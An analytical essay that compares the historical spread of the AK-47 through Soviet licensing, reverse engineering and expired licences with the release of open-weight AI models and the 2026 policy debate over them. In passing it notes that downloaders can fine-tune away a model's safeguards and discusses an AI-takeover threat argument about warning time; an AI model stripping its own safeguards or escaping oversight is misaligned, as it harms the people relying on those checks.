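# The Spread of the AK-47 as a Precedent for Openly Released AI Model Weights

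## The rifle, the model file and what a precedent would show

The AK-47 is an assault rifle that the Soviet army adopted in 1949. Factories in dozens of countries have since made it or close copies of it, at first under Soviet licences and later largely without them. An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, anyone may download. Developers cannot recall the copies once they have published the weights, so people look for an older technology that also spread beyond its makers' control. The AK-47 is an obvious candidate because it is cheap, almost anyone can use it, and nobody has ever recalled it, but it is much less clear whether its history predicts anything about model files.

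The question became pressing in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Chinese open-weight models already held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using such models.

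Industry answered with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 names on 24 July, and three days later Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed Google and OpenAI among the signatories too. The signatories wanted no restrictions, but they conceded that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, denied ever wanting a ban and also conceded that weights, once out, "cannot be withdrawn". The two camps therefore agree that release is irreversible but disagree about what follows from it.

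### The rifle

Jenzen-Jones (2017), in *Global Development and Production of Self-loading Service Rifles*, traces the idea behind the AK-47 to wartime Germany. German designers had concluded that the standard rifle cartridge was more powerful than infantrymen needed, so they built a rifle around a shorter, lighter one. A soldier could fire it automatically at close range and still hit targets at the distances where most fighting happened. Germany made only about 440,000 of these rifles. Kalashnikov's team took up the same idea and left generous gaps between the moving parts, so their rifle kept working even when it was full of dirt. It was also easy for conscripts to learn.

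Although the AK-47 is famous for its simplicity, the Soviet Union needed about ten years to learn to make it cheaply. The first production rifles had a receiver (the housing that holds the working parts) stamped from sheet steel, but Soviet factories had to reject so many of them that they switched to machining the receiver from solid metal, which cost more. A stamped receiver that worked at scale arrived only in 1959 with the AKM, a modernised model about a kilogram lighter. Most foreign factories made versions of the AKM, so many of the guns that newspapers call AK-47s are other models. "AK-type rifle" is the safer name for the whole family.

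Jenzen-Jones, writing for the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, estimates that at least 76 million rifles in the AK family have been made, over 40 per cent of the roughly 175 million self-loading service rifles (military rifles that chamber the next round by themselves) ever produced. The next largest family, the American AR-10 and AR-15 types, numbers about 13 million. Researchers have identified nearly 200 variants, copies and derivatives of the AK.

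Other estimates of the total vary widely. The arms historian Edward Ezell estimated 30 to 50 million in 1986. The campaign group Control Arms gave 50 to 70 million in 2006, the journalist C.J. Chivers 100 million in 2011, and the broadcaster Voice of Russia 150 million in 2013. Some of the spread is due to factories making more rifles between estimates. Most of the rest comes from missing records. No international body collects production figures, and for some models nobody outside the factory knows the output. Jenzen-Jones based his estimate on the size of the country's army and the number of rifles it had held before when he had no data for a type of rifle.

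The 76 million figure includes fairly distant relatives such as the Israeli Galil but leaves out rifles made for civilian buyers. It covers all the rifles made, including those that no longer exist. The research stops in 2015. Russian sources put world output at about a million a year, and if that rate has held, the total is now about 87 million. The 150 million figure looks like an outlier, while 76 million is a reasonable minimum. The difference doesn't affect any argument about AI.

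### The model file

Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power and produces a file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls weights "widely available" when the public can download them from the internet or get them another way.

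Most people instead use AI as a hosted service. The user types a request, the company's computers process it, and only the answer comes back. Because the weights stay with the company, it can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, or replace the model with a safer version overnight. It can also sell customisation without releasing the weights. OpenAI, for instance, has let customers fine-tune its models (train them further on the customer's own examples) through its own interface, where it can forbid certain kinds of training material.

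Anyone who downloads a model can use it without an intermediary. They can fine-tune it on anything and remove its safeguards, the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Bengio and Hadfield-Menell write that open-weight models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee against any of this, since thieves can steal the weights. But theft defeats the purpose of keeping a model closed, while open weights are released so that people can copy them freely.

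"Open-weight" also implies less openness than "open-source", a term that many companies prefer. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code used to build it. An open-weight release may include neither the training data nor the training code, and its licence may restrict use. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.2. Anyone could download the model, but the licence prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

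### What a precedent has to share

A precedent supports a prediction only if the two cases are alike in the respects that produced the outcome. Comparing the rifle with the model file therefore means looking at what people copy, who copies it, what copying costs them, what controls they face and what harm the copies do.

Kalashnikov rifles spread separately from the ability to make them. The rifles moved by sale, gift and theft, while making them required a factory and people who knew how to run it. With a model file, anyone who has one copy can make another. But having the file does not enable someone to build the next model. Nobel and colleagues point out that an engineer outside Meta could not have used the Llama 2 weights to produce Llama 3, because Meta kept the training data.

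Governments and state arsenals made most of the rifles, whereas anyone with an internet connection can copy a model file. Every rifle takes steel and labour to make, while copying a file costs almost nothing and the main expense is running the model. Governments could also at least enforce rifle controls on crates that had to cross a border.

The rifle and the model file differ most in the harm they do. A rifle has one purpose, and Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, cites an estimate that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people a year. Most uses of an AI model are harmless, and the harms that worry people most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, have mostly not happened yet. Özcan and colleagues, writing in July 2025, knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating that as evidence of safety, which seems right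 because the technology changes so fast.

Someone who says open weights will be "the next AK-47" may mean that copies will spread, that controls will fail, or that serious harm will follow. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The signatories and Amodei both concede that copies will spread. It is harder to tell from the rifle's history whether controls failed. Much of the production behind the total of seventy-six million rifles began as Soviet policy, under Soviet licences, and a count of copies cannot distinguish a control that broke from one that nobody tried to impose. Counting copies of AI models has the same problem. A company that publishes weights has decided not to control them, so any control that might fail has to act somewhere else. The measures Amodei favours mostly act earlier: keeping advanced chips out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training one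 model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities), and requiring safety tests before release.

People disagree mainly about the claim about harm. The letter's signatories argue that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers', and that open weights supply them. Anthropic's chief executive thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might move quickly with widely available materials while a defence takes years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a more relaxed view, because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are themselves safe, that lead gives the world half a year of warning before a dangerous ability is free to download. The argument is about the threat of an AI takeover, and it has some force there. But it depends on the lead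 lasting, which Kimi K3 suggests it may not, and even with a warning, model weights can't be recalled once they are released.

### Earlier comparisons

No published work seems to apply the AK-47 precedent directly to model weights. The closest text in the AI debate is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which concerned weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the early signatories.

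The signatories reasoned that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would follow. Because these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials, every significant power would mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists and warlords. In this sense "autonomous weapons will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and the signatories wanted a ban before the race began. The analogy holds up fairly well, since it assumes that governments make the weapons and leakage comes later, which is roughly what happened with the rifle. But it concerns physical weapons that someone must build one at a time, so it applies only partly to a downloadable file.

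*Power to the People* (Cronin, 2020) offers a fuller theory of why some technologies become favourite tools of terrorists and insurgents while others that are often better never do. Cronin mainly distinguishes closed innovation, where governments or elites restrict access, from open innovation, where the public can buy a technology, pass it on and find new uses for it. Technologies that spread among violent groups tend to be cheap, simple, easy to carry and useful for several purposes, and it helps if they make a good symbol. Her two historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov.

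The AK-47 began as a closed technology, according to Boyd Brown's review in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book with Cronin's reply. Stalin kept the rifle secret, and the Soviet Union armed North Korea for the Korean War without including it. It spread after his death, when Soviet leaders chose to share it. Dynamite, by contrast, was a commercial product that imitators copied almost at once. Deborah Avant groups both under open innovation in the same roundtable, but Brown's account is more careful. The difference matters for open weights because publishing a model resembles the sale of dynamite more than the first decade of the AK-47.

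Cronin also links the rifle to rebels' success against states. In the data she uses, rebels won 34.9 per cent of these wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is only one reason for the increase. Even that is hard to establish, because decolonisation and superpower sponsorship happened in the same years.

Avant's objections also matter for applying the argument to AI. She argues that the features that attract terrorists to a technology (low cost, ease of use, many uses) also make it valuable to everyone else, and that governments misuse technology too. She also asks why the book covers dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other technologies. Cronin answers that she chose them because their impact was exceptional, and that she did examine explosives that failed to catch on. Her selection is a reasonable way to explain how these two technologies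 spread, but it cannot show how likely the next cheap and useful technology is to spread the same way.

Jennifer Spindel, another of the reviewers, makes a point about drones that also applies to AI. Once a rifle or a stick of dynamite had been made, its user no longer needed the maker. Modern products often stay connected to their manufacturer, as drones from the Chinese company DJI did when they sent it location data at every launch. A hosted AI model also keeps this connection, while an open-weight model can be used without its developer, as a rifle can without its maker.

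People have also compared open models to other weapons. Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons, told Transformer in *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights* that releasing such a model means giving away a bomb with no sure way to defuse it. This is a striking claim from someone who has championed free software for decades, but it concerns harm and doesn't address how the model would spread.

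### The open-source alternative

Defenders of open weights cite Linux as their precedent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has compared open models to the free operating system, whose code programmers everywhere could study and improve. Linux overtook its closed rivals and now runs most web servers and phones. The Nvidia letter opens with the same history.

Nobel and colleagues accept that outsiders can probe an open-weight model for flaws in ways a closed one does not allow, and that small firms can build products on it without asking permission for each use. But the comparison weakens once someone finds a flaw. A Linux programmer can trace a fault to its source and submit a fix for everyone to use. An outsider with only the weights can adjust the model's behaviour but usually cannot identify the training data that caused the problem or retrain the model without that data. Nobel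 and colleagues compare this to trying to work out a recipe from the finished cake. They add that the same limitation may make open-weight models somewhat less dangerous than fully open ones, because malicious users cannot rebuild them either.

When Linux developers fix a security hole, most users want the fix and install it. But someone misusing a model, like someone misusing a rifle, has no reason to replace it with a safer version, and the developer cannot make them.

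## Spread by permission: Soviet production licences and open model releases

The Soviet Union deliberately started the spread of the AK-47. The rifle was a state secret for its first six years in service. According to a writer for The Firearm Blog, a trade site, whose father served in the Soviet army at the time, soldiers had to carry the rifle in a cotton case when away from the shooting range. After practice they picked up every spent cartridge, because a spy who found one might work out that the army had a new weapon. The factory was in Izhevsk, a closed city missing from some maps. But in 1955 it had to send rifles to Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and Hungary, and host teams of foreign engineers learning how to make them.

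Some of this is family memory, but the date fits a HistoryNet extract from C.J. Chivers's book *The Gun*. When Stalin died in 1953, a single plant in the Urals was making the AK-47. Three years later China had a production line as well.

### The terms of a Soviet licence

Under a production licence, the owner of a design lets another manufacturer make it on agreed conditions but keeps ownership. Western arms companies sold licences to earn royalties and to reach markets they couldn't easily serve from home. The Soviet Union mainly wanted political influence, according to Small Arms Survey's *Multiplying the Sources*. *Multiplying the Sources* relies heavily on work by the researcher Maxim Pyadushkin for its account of how the system operated.

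The Soviet Union gave permission to make the rifle only to allied governments that had already ordered a large number of finished ones. The order kept Soviet factories busy, and the ally's soldiers were training with the rifle before local production began. The two governments then settled the licence in an exchange of letters attached to a military cooperation agreement. Most licensees paid no royalty, though Libya was one of the few that did.

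In return, the licensee agreed to make rifles only for its own needs and to ask Moscow before exporting any to a third country or modernising the design. Every agreement restricted exports through a retransfer condition, a term that forbids passing on the product or the technology without the owner's consent. Warsaw Pact members had some freedom to pass licensed weapons to one another. Some licences also had an end date. The Eastern European ones ran for 25 years, according to Petosevic's *Russia to Defend Kalashnikov Rights* (2009), a news item from an intellectual-property firm.

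The Soviet Union had been using terms like these since before the AK-47 entered service. Germuska's *In a State of Technological Subjection* (2010) shows that when Hungary negotiated for Soviet weapon designs in February 1948, it could not pass the licences to anyone else or make more than a permitted quantity. Germuska worked from Hungarian archives, and his examples are mostly artillery and ammunition, but they still give a good idea of what happened in factories after the agreements were made.

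In January 1949 the Diósgyőr works, an old Hungarian arms factory, received one Soviet anti-tank gun and one Soviet howitzer. The official drawings were late, so the Hungarians spent five months drawing all the parts themselves. The Soviet documents arrived at the end of the year and filled about fifteen cubic metres. The factory had too few translators and did not know the numbering system, so it could use the documents only to improve its own drawings. It began production in March 1950 and stopped in May, when a Soviet adviser arrived. From then on it followed the Soviet instructions.

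Soviet licences came with a lot of supervision. By the autumn of 1951, 33 Soviet advisers were working in Hungary's arms industry, and factories needed the advisers' agreement to depart from the licensed methods. Germuska concludes that the advisory system served mainly to control the satellite countries and only secondarily to transfer technology. He also finds that Moscow mostly handed over second-rate technology, partly for secrecy and partly to keep the allied armies subordinate.

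The AK-47 doesn't fit that last finding. In 1959 Hungary began making a version that Izhevsk had only started producing in 1955. Hungarian engineers returned to Izhevsk in 1961 to learn how to make the AKM, just two years after its introduction. In a 1954 report, the Soviet planning committee complained that uncoordinated licensing had left the allies making a jumble of mostly outdated weapons, which may be one reason for the change. To have allied armies that could fight alongside its own, Moscow had to give them the weapons its own soldiers carried.

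### The licensees

China was the first to receive the design. The Soviet army agreed in 1951 to supply it with the specifications of eight types of weapon, but these did not include the AK-47. Khrushchev later shared it, and in 1956 a factory in Beian began making the Chinese version, the Type 56. North Korea got the technology in 1958, and Hungary's first rifles left a Budapest factory in 1959. Poland and East Germany were also making the rifle by the end of the 1950s, and Bulgaria and Romania by the mid-1960s.

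In Europe, production spread through the Warsaw Pact, the military alliance that Moscow formed with its satellites in 1955. That autumn the national commanders received instructions, in a secret memorandum, to equip their forces with "accepted systems of armaments", which in practice meant Soviet ones. A common rifle and cartridge would simplify training and spare each country the cost of designing its own. Chivers argues that this also helped lead to overproduction. Subsidised plants in the planned economies of Bulgaria, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania worked to output targets rather than customer demand. Together they could make far more rifles than their countries' armies and police would ever need, and all five countries became exporters.

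Moscow also let some licensees pass the technology on. Bulgaria sub-licensed Algeria and Tanzania with Soviet permission, and Hungary did the same for Malta and Mozambique. Romania sub-licensed Zimbabwe. These sub-licences are weak evidence of actual production, since none of the five countries appears in the Small Arms Survey's list of the 52 that were making foreign-designed small arms and light weapons in 2006.

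China went further and became a source itself. Albania quit the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and turned to Beijing for help, and by about 1974 it was making a copy of the Type 56, according to The Firearm Blog's *Chinese AKs* (2023). Moscow is unlikely to have agreed to this, since it had fallen out with both countries by then. But this too was a government deliberately equipping an ally, without any need for theft.

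### Design or distribution

The economist Phillip Killicoat argues in Small Arms Survey's *What Price the Kalashnikov?* that the AK-47's simplicity and toughness, the usual explanation for its success, do not fully account for it. The rifle is less accurate than comparable weapons, has a shorter range and is less safe for the person firing it. Other assault rifles are almost as easy to use, but none has been nearly as popular.

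Chivers thinks the AK-47 spread mainly because of Soviet policy. Khrushchev discovered that he could use rifles to win friends and to arm people who would make trouble for the West, so he increased production and gave the technology away. On this view, the AK-47 would have spread even if it had been a somewhat worse gun.

The FAL, made by the Belgian company FN Herstal, offers a rough test. Jenzen-Jones reports that more than 90 countries adopted it. FN licensed it aggressively and helped at least 15 manufacturers produce it. The rifle was a great commercial success, yet factories worldwide have made only about 5.5 million, compared with at least 76 million AK-type rifles. A good product and many willing customers are evidently not enough for a rifle to reach the AK's scale.

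The comparison is an imperfect test. The FAL fires a more powerful cartridge than the AK-47, so it kicks harder and its ammunition weighs more. The Soviet and Chinese armies were also enormous, but their size supports Chivers's argument, because a few governments decided what all those soldiers would carry.

Policy alone doesn't explain the rifle's spread either. The same licensing system also handed out howitzers and radar sets, which guerrillas could not carry around and hide as they could a rifle. Chivers himself accepts that the AK-47 was an effective weapon, and that in Vietnam it proved far superior to the American M-16. Policy probably accounts for the number of rifles and the location of the factories, and the design for why almost anyone could use one after it left government hands.

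Killicoat suggests that the AK-47 spread through what economists call "path dependence", in which a small early lead grows until switching to an alternative costs too much, even if the alternative is as good or better. In his account, the rifle's lead came from the large stocks that Moscow gave to friendly governments and rebels, and from a design that was not subject to copyright. By the time other rifles were competing for the same buyers, armies already had ammunition and trained soldiers for the AK-47.

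The AK-47's design was free in the sense that the manufacturer did not patent it until 1997 and most licensees paid nothing. But the licensees had promised not to export the rifles they made, so the AK-47 gained its early lead under rules meant to keep it inside the Soviet alliance.

Giving a design away doesn't guarantee that it will become the standard. In 1951, while NATO was looking for a common rifle, FN offered the United States the right to make the FAL for free. The US Army declined, fearing it might owe royalties anyway, and later adopted an American design. The Warsaw Pact avoided this problem because Moscow chose for all its members.

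### Why companies publish weights

FN's offer looks more like an open-weight release than anything the Soviet Union did, because FN was willing to give away something it could have sold, hoping it would become the standard. AI developers have similar reasons for releasing weights, though these vary with how each company makes its money.

Some companies that release open models make their money from other products. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that publishing the Llama models did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to AI models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, after years of building apps on Apple's terms. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and Amazon, which released an open-weight model called Ergo in December 2026, rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells AI chips. All three can gain if a free model gets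 more people running AI.

That explanation doesn't work for Moonshot, DeepSeek or the French company Mistral, which are mainly AI developers. They sell hosted access to the same models they give away. They can still find customers because models as large as Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 4 need expensive hardware, and most people would rather pay someone else to run them. Publishing the weights also brings in users who might never have tried a little-known company's paid service, and some of them become customers.

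In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason for openness. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead when technology is changing fast, and that its lasting advantage is its people. Openness, he said, earns respect and helps to attract them. This is plausible for a firm that is catching up, but a company with a clear lead has more to lose by publishing.

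Open weights also hurt competitors that charge for their models. Unless the licence forbids it, any hosting company can run a published model and rent it out, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. A closed developer has to charge more than that to recover its training costs. But the same competition reduces the open developer's own hosting income, so the strategy better suits a company with another business or patient investors.

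National strategy is the motive closest to Khrushchev's. The Nvidia letter presented open weights as a matter of American leadership. Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). The hope is that people who build on a country's models will keep using them, much as armies that had stocked Soviet ammunition kept using Soviet rifles.

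The AK-47 is a poor guide to how long an early lead in open models will last, because models are much easier to replace than rifles. An army that drops the AK-47 needs new guns, ammunition and training, while a developer using a marketplace such as OpenRouter can often try a different model the same afternoon. Meta's Llama was the best-known open-weight family in 2024, but by July 2026 Chinese models had overtaken it on OpenRouter. The tools and habits that develop around a model may still discourage switching, but so far an early lead seems to matter much less for models than it did for the AK-47.

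Executives have an interest in making commercial decisions sound public-spirited, particularly while governments are discussing restrictions, so their actions when circumstances change are better evidence than their statements. A year after defending open models, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and gave safety as the reason. Whatever his motives, he was treating openness as a decision to make again for each new model.

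### Loss or choice

Manufacturing know-how is as hard to recall as published weights. Small Arms Survey points out that once a country has acquired it from another, it keeps it even if the two governments fall out. Moscow's relations with China broke down within a few years of the first Type 56, but the factory in Beian could keep working without Soviet approval.

But Moscow had tried to keep considerable control. It chose recipients one at a time, made them buy rifles first, and kept a veto over exports and design changes. A company that publishes weights does not choose who receives them. It may attach a licence with conditions, as Meta did, but these apply to whoever downloads the file. The company also has no equivalent of the Soviet adviser who could stop the production line at Diósgyőr.

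The Soviet Union did lose control of the AK-47, as the phrase "beyond control" implies, even though it chose to license production. Moscow had reserved the right to decide where the rifles went, and many licensees later exported them without asking. An AI developer that lets anyone download its model has mostly not reserved that right, so it loses control only if people break a condition that it cared about and had some means of enforcing.

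An owner's decision to share a technology can also take control away from people who had no part in that decision. Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3, American officials could still try to restrict its use but could no longer prevent its release. The governments that later faced rebels with Kalashnikovs were in a similar position, since nobody had consulted them in 1955 about letting the engineers into Izhevsk. In both cases the owner had the best chance to prevent the spread, before the first transfer. The AK-47's owner was a state with a foreign policy, whereas the owner of an open-weight model is usually a company trying to win customers.

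## How factories came to make the rifle without permission

Yugoslavia had to reverse engineer the rifle, working out how to make it by taking examples apart. Unlike some other countries, it did not send engineers to Izhevsk. Tito had broken with Stalin in 1948, the Soviet advisers had gone home, and Soviet generals had drawn up plans for an invasion. Many of the factories that Russia now accuses of copying learned to make the rifle from Soviet engineers, though most people probably imagine reverse engineering when they hear about copied Kalashnikovs.

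### Copying from samples

Yugoslavia wanted an assault rifle well before it obtained an AK. Its army had kept some German wartime rifles, and the country began tests towards a similar weapon in 1952–53, according to The Firearm Blog's *Zastava's First Kalashnikov, The M64*. The first AKs arrived in 1959, when two Albanian border guards fled across the border with new Soviet-made rifles, which went to the Zastava arms factory in Kragujevac.

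The engineers could measure every part of their two rifles, but two were too few to show how much a part could vary before the rifle stopped working properly. Soviet drawings would have included this information. According to Onokoy (2024), in *Zastava M64. Part 1. The Unusual History of Yugoslavian AKs*, Tito got around the problem by secretly buying 2,000 AKs while visiting an African country that had received them from the Soviet Union as military aid. The seller was most likely Egypt, according to The Firearm Blog. So even engineers without Soviet help learned from rifles that the Soviet Union had given away.

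Zastava had a prototype, the M64, by 1964, but the army did not adopt its successor, the M70, until 1970, according to The Firearm Blog's *The Yugo M70, It's More Than Just Another AK*. Much of the delay came from the generals, some of whom thought an automatic weapon for every soldier was excessive. They changed their minds after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when every Soviet soldier carried an AK of some kind. Even then, the defence ministry discussed buying rifles for its special forces from the Soviet Union, which annoyed Zastava's engineers.

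Five years is therefore a better estimate of the copying time than eleven, but it is still rough. Zastava already made military rifles, including a version of the Soviet SKS, so a less experienced factory might have needed longer. But its engineers were also planning a family of weapons and adding their own features, such as fittings for rifle grenades, so a plain copy might have taken less time. China's Hanyang Arsenal worked from less material. According to Jenzen-Jones, it took apart a Browning M1917 from a travelling arms dealer and had a copy in production by October 1921.

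Zastava's problem looks more like distillation than downloading a model, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs has only those samples to learn from and still has to build its own model.

### Licences that ran out

Bulgaria received a Soviet licence in the second half of the 1950s, so it didn't have to reverse-engineer the rifle. Its factory in Kazanlak may have made its first rifles as early as 1958, the date given in Modern Firearms' *Arsenal AK assault rifles (Bulgaria)*. By 1982 the factory had made a million, for export as well as for Bulgaria's own forces. Relations were good enough that some limited editions carried Mikhail Kalashnikov's signature.

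The licence expired around 1999, according to the Small Arms Survey, but the factory, now a company called Arsenal, kept making the rifle. In 2003 the Bulgarians won a contract to supply 40,000 rifles to the new Iraqi army.

OCCRP's *Kalashnikovs Used in Paris Terror Attacks ‘Were Made in Bulgaria’* (2015) reports both sides of the resulting dispute. Vladimir Grodetsky, who ran Izhmash, the Russian company that makes the rifle in Izhevsk, called production after the expiry date "piracy". Arsenal's chief executive, Nikolay Ibushev, said his factory made new, modern guns based on the AK-47, with many improvements, under a patent and licence unrelated to the Russian company.

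The 1999 date is a bit odd, because with the 25-year term of the Eastern European licences, Bulgaria's should have run out in the early 1980s, while the Soviet Union still existed. The two governments may have renewed it, or a later agreement may have covered newer models. Arsenal's *Our history* lists an assault rifle in a newer Soviet calibre among its products of 1984–86, which would fit a later agreement but doesn't prove one. The Russian government says that "most" of the Soviet licences have expired, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the licences.

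"Unlicensed production" normally means any manufacture without the owner's agreement, including manufacture that continues after a licence has expired. The term therefore covers both Zastava, which never had permission, and Kazanlak, which had it for about forty years and needed no new machines or skills to continue after it ended. The Small Arms Survey found more unlicensed than licensed production of military rifles in Europe, because several former Eastern Bloc countries had kept making them after their licences expired. Most of the unlicensed production there did not involve stolen drawings.

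Unlicensed production of shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, which are far harder than rifles to copy from samples, has owed much more to expired licences than to copying. The Small Arms Survey found no confirmed unlicensed production of any non-Soviet type. But Moscow had licensed nine countries to make its missiles, and six of them were still making them after the licences had expired.

Unlicensed production isn't always illegal. Jenzen-Jones gives the example of early twentieth-century Spain, where a patent lapsed if its owner did not start production in the country within three years. The big foreign gunmakers had no factories there, so Spanish firms could lawfully copy their pistols. These firms sold hundreds of thousands of copied handguns to the French army during the First World War.

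### Extra rifles and altered rifles

A factory can also make weapons without permission by exceeding a limit set in its licence. The Small Arms Survey mentions this practice but doesn't name a factory that did it.

Venezuela's 2006 licence for the AK-103, a modern AK-type rifle, suggests that a factory making more rifles than its licence allowed would be hard to spot. Published accounts give the limit as 900,000 rifles over ten years, but also as 25,000 a year, which would allow only 250,000. An outsider who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether a factory has passed it. Izhmash planned to supply the rifles as kits for assembly, so it could at least count the kits.

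The Soviet licences for the AK set a vaguer limit, allowing production only for the licensee's own needs. Bulgaria had made a million rifles by 1982, which looks like far more than a country of about nine million people needed. But Moscow could approve exports, and there seems to be no public record of how many rifles it approved for export.

A maker can instead change the weapon a little and call the result a new design, which needs no licence. Arsenal partly defends itself this way. A clearer example is Mexico's handling of a German rifle, the Heckler & Koch G36. In 2005 Mexico's defence ministry announced that it would make the G36 under licence and spend $27 million on German machinery. It then calculated that a rifle of its own would cost $4.4 million to research, develop and produce, and chose that instead. The Mexican rifle, the FX05, looks almost exactly like a G36. In January 2007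 Heckler & Koch confirmed that Mexico had no licence, and was still investigating whether Mexico had copied parts of the firing mechanism.

Israel's Galil, which Jenzen-Jones counts in the AK family, is harder to classify because it changes the design substantially. The Small Arms Survey's 2006 list of borrowed technology shows Israel borrowing only a Belgian pistol, and otherwise treats it as an original owner whose designs other countries make. The same research centre has thus published one count that includes the Galil as a kind of Kalashnikov and another that treats it as an Israeli invention.

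Other countries then based rifles on the Galil. South Africa's R4, made under apartheid, was a copy, and it remains unclear whether Israel licensed it. Croatia's APS95 also draws heavily on the Galil, with some local changes. Neither factory had needed anything from Moscow, so any claim against them presumably belonged to the Israeli manufacturer. Anyone counting "Kalashnikovs" has to decide which of these rifles to include, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

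### Copies of copies

Some factories copied rifles that were already unlicensed copies. China made the CQ, an unlicensed version of the American M16, and Iran then made an unlicensed version of the CQ.

Bangladesh's state ordnance factory makes a Chinese rifle, the Type 81, under a Chinese licence. The Small Arms Survey classes the Type 81 as a Soviet Kalashnikov that China copied without permission. On that account, China had no right to grant the licence. Pakistan has a similar arrangement for a heavy machine gun.

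This may be unfair to Bangladesh. Jenzen-Jones quotes a reference book that contrasts the Type 81, built to last 20,000 rounds, with China's "AK copies" such as the Type 56, built to last 10,000 to 15,000. If the Type 81 is a Chinese design partly derived from the Kalashnikov, Bangladesh's licence is an ordinary one. The Iranian CQ is a much clearer example of a copy of a copy, although it isn't a Kalashnikov.

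### The 2006 count

The Small Arms Survey tried to count all these arrangements by searching open sources up to the end of August 2006 for military small arms and light weapons that one country was making with another's technology. It found 212 cases, in which 17 countries originally owned the technology and 52 made the weapons.

They classified a case as licensed only if a source used the word "licensed" or "licence", and as unlicensed only if a source used a term such as "unauthorized copy". They classified all other cases as unclear.

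| Cases to August 2006 | Total | Licensed | Unlicensed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All small arms and light weapons | 212 | 121 (57%) | 51 (24%) | 40 (19%) |
| Weapons of Russian or Soviet origin | 82 | 22 (27%) | 33 (40%) | 27 (33%) |
| Military rifles and carbines of any origin | 55 | 35 (64%) | 14 (25%) | 6 (11%) |

Roughly a quarter of the cases involving Soviet designs had a licence, compared with about three-quarters of those involving other countries' designs. It is unclear whether another 27 of the Soviet cases were licensed, so the unlicensed share for Soviet designs could be anywhere from 40 to 73 per cent.

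These figures are mostly not about Kalashnikovs, though people sometimes use them as if they were. Only 21 of the 82 Soviet-origin cases involve rifles or carbines of any kind, and the rest involve other weapons, such as missiles and machine guns. The figures are also counts of arrangements, not guns, so a plant that made a few hundred pistols counts as much as one that made a million rifles.

### Are 90 per cent of Kalashnikovs unlicensed?

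A much higher figure, that about nine in ten Kalashnikovs are unlicensed, circulates in the press and goes back to the Izhmash factory. In 2007 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried an agency report from the factory that Russia made only 100,000 of the roughly one million Kalashnikov-type rifles produced each year. Other reports from Russian sources put Russia's share at 10 to 12 per cent and described all the rest as unlicensed copies.

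But 90 per cent is the share made outside Russia, which is the same as the unlicensed share only if no foreign factory has a valid licence. Izhmash came close to claiming that. *Russia cracks down on fake Kalashnikovs* (Isachenkov, 2009) reports Grodetsky's view that Venezuela was the only fully legitimate licence holder. This treats all the Soviet licences as void. It is also hard to reconcile with the licence that Russia itself had granted to India a few years earlier, according to the Small Arms Survey.

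The total of a million a year is doubtful as well. The Small Arms Survey estimates world production of all military small arms at 700,000 to 900,000 a year. It estimates that factories using someone else's technology made 320,000 to 350,000 assault rifles a year. Even if all of those had been AK types, Russia's 100,000 would have been more than a fifth of all AK-type rifles made.

The Survey's numbers are rough too. It multiplied an average of about 10,000 weapons a year per licence, based on ten countries, by the 55 rifle cases, so one very large Chinese arsenal could skew the result. Still, the lower estimate seems more believable for the 2000s, because by then cold-war surplus had flooded the market and demand for new Russian rifles had fallen. A million a year is plausible as a long-run average, since 76 million rifles between 1949 and 2015 is more than 1.1 million a year, but that average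 includes the decades when the Soviet and Chinese armies were equipping themselves.

Izhmash also had a reason to prefer a high estimate. It put its losses from foreign production at $360 million a year, which is exactly what 900,000 rifles would have earned at its average price of $400. The factory seems to have assumed that each foreign rifle replaced a Russian one sold at full price. But its own officials said some Chinese rifles cost only $80, and many of the people who bought them would surely not have paid $400.

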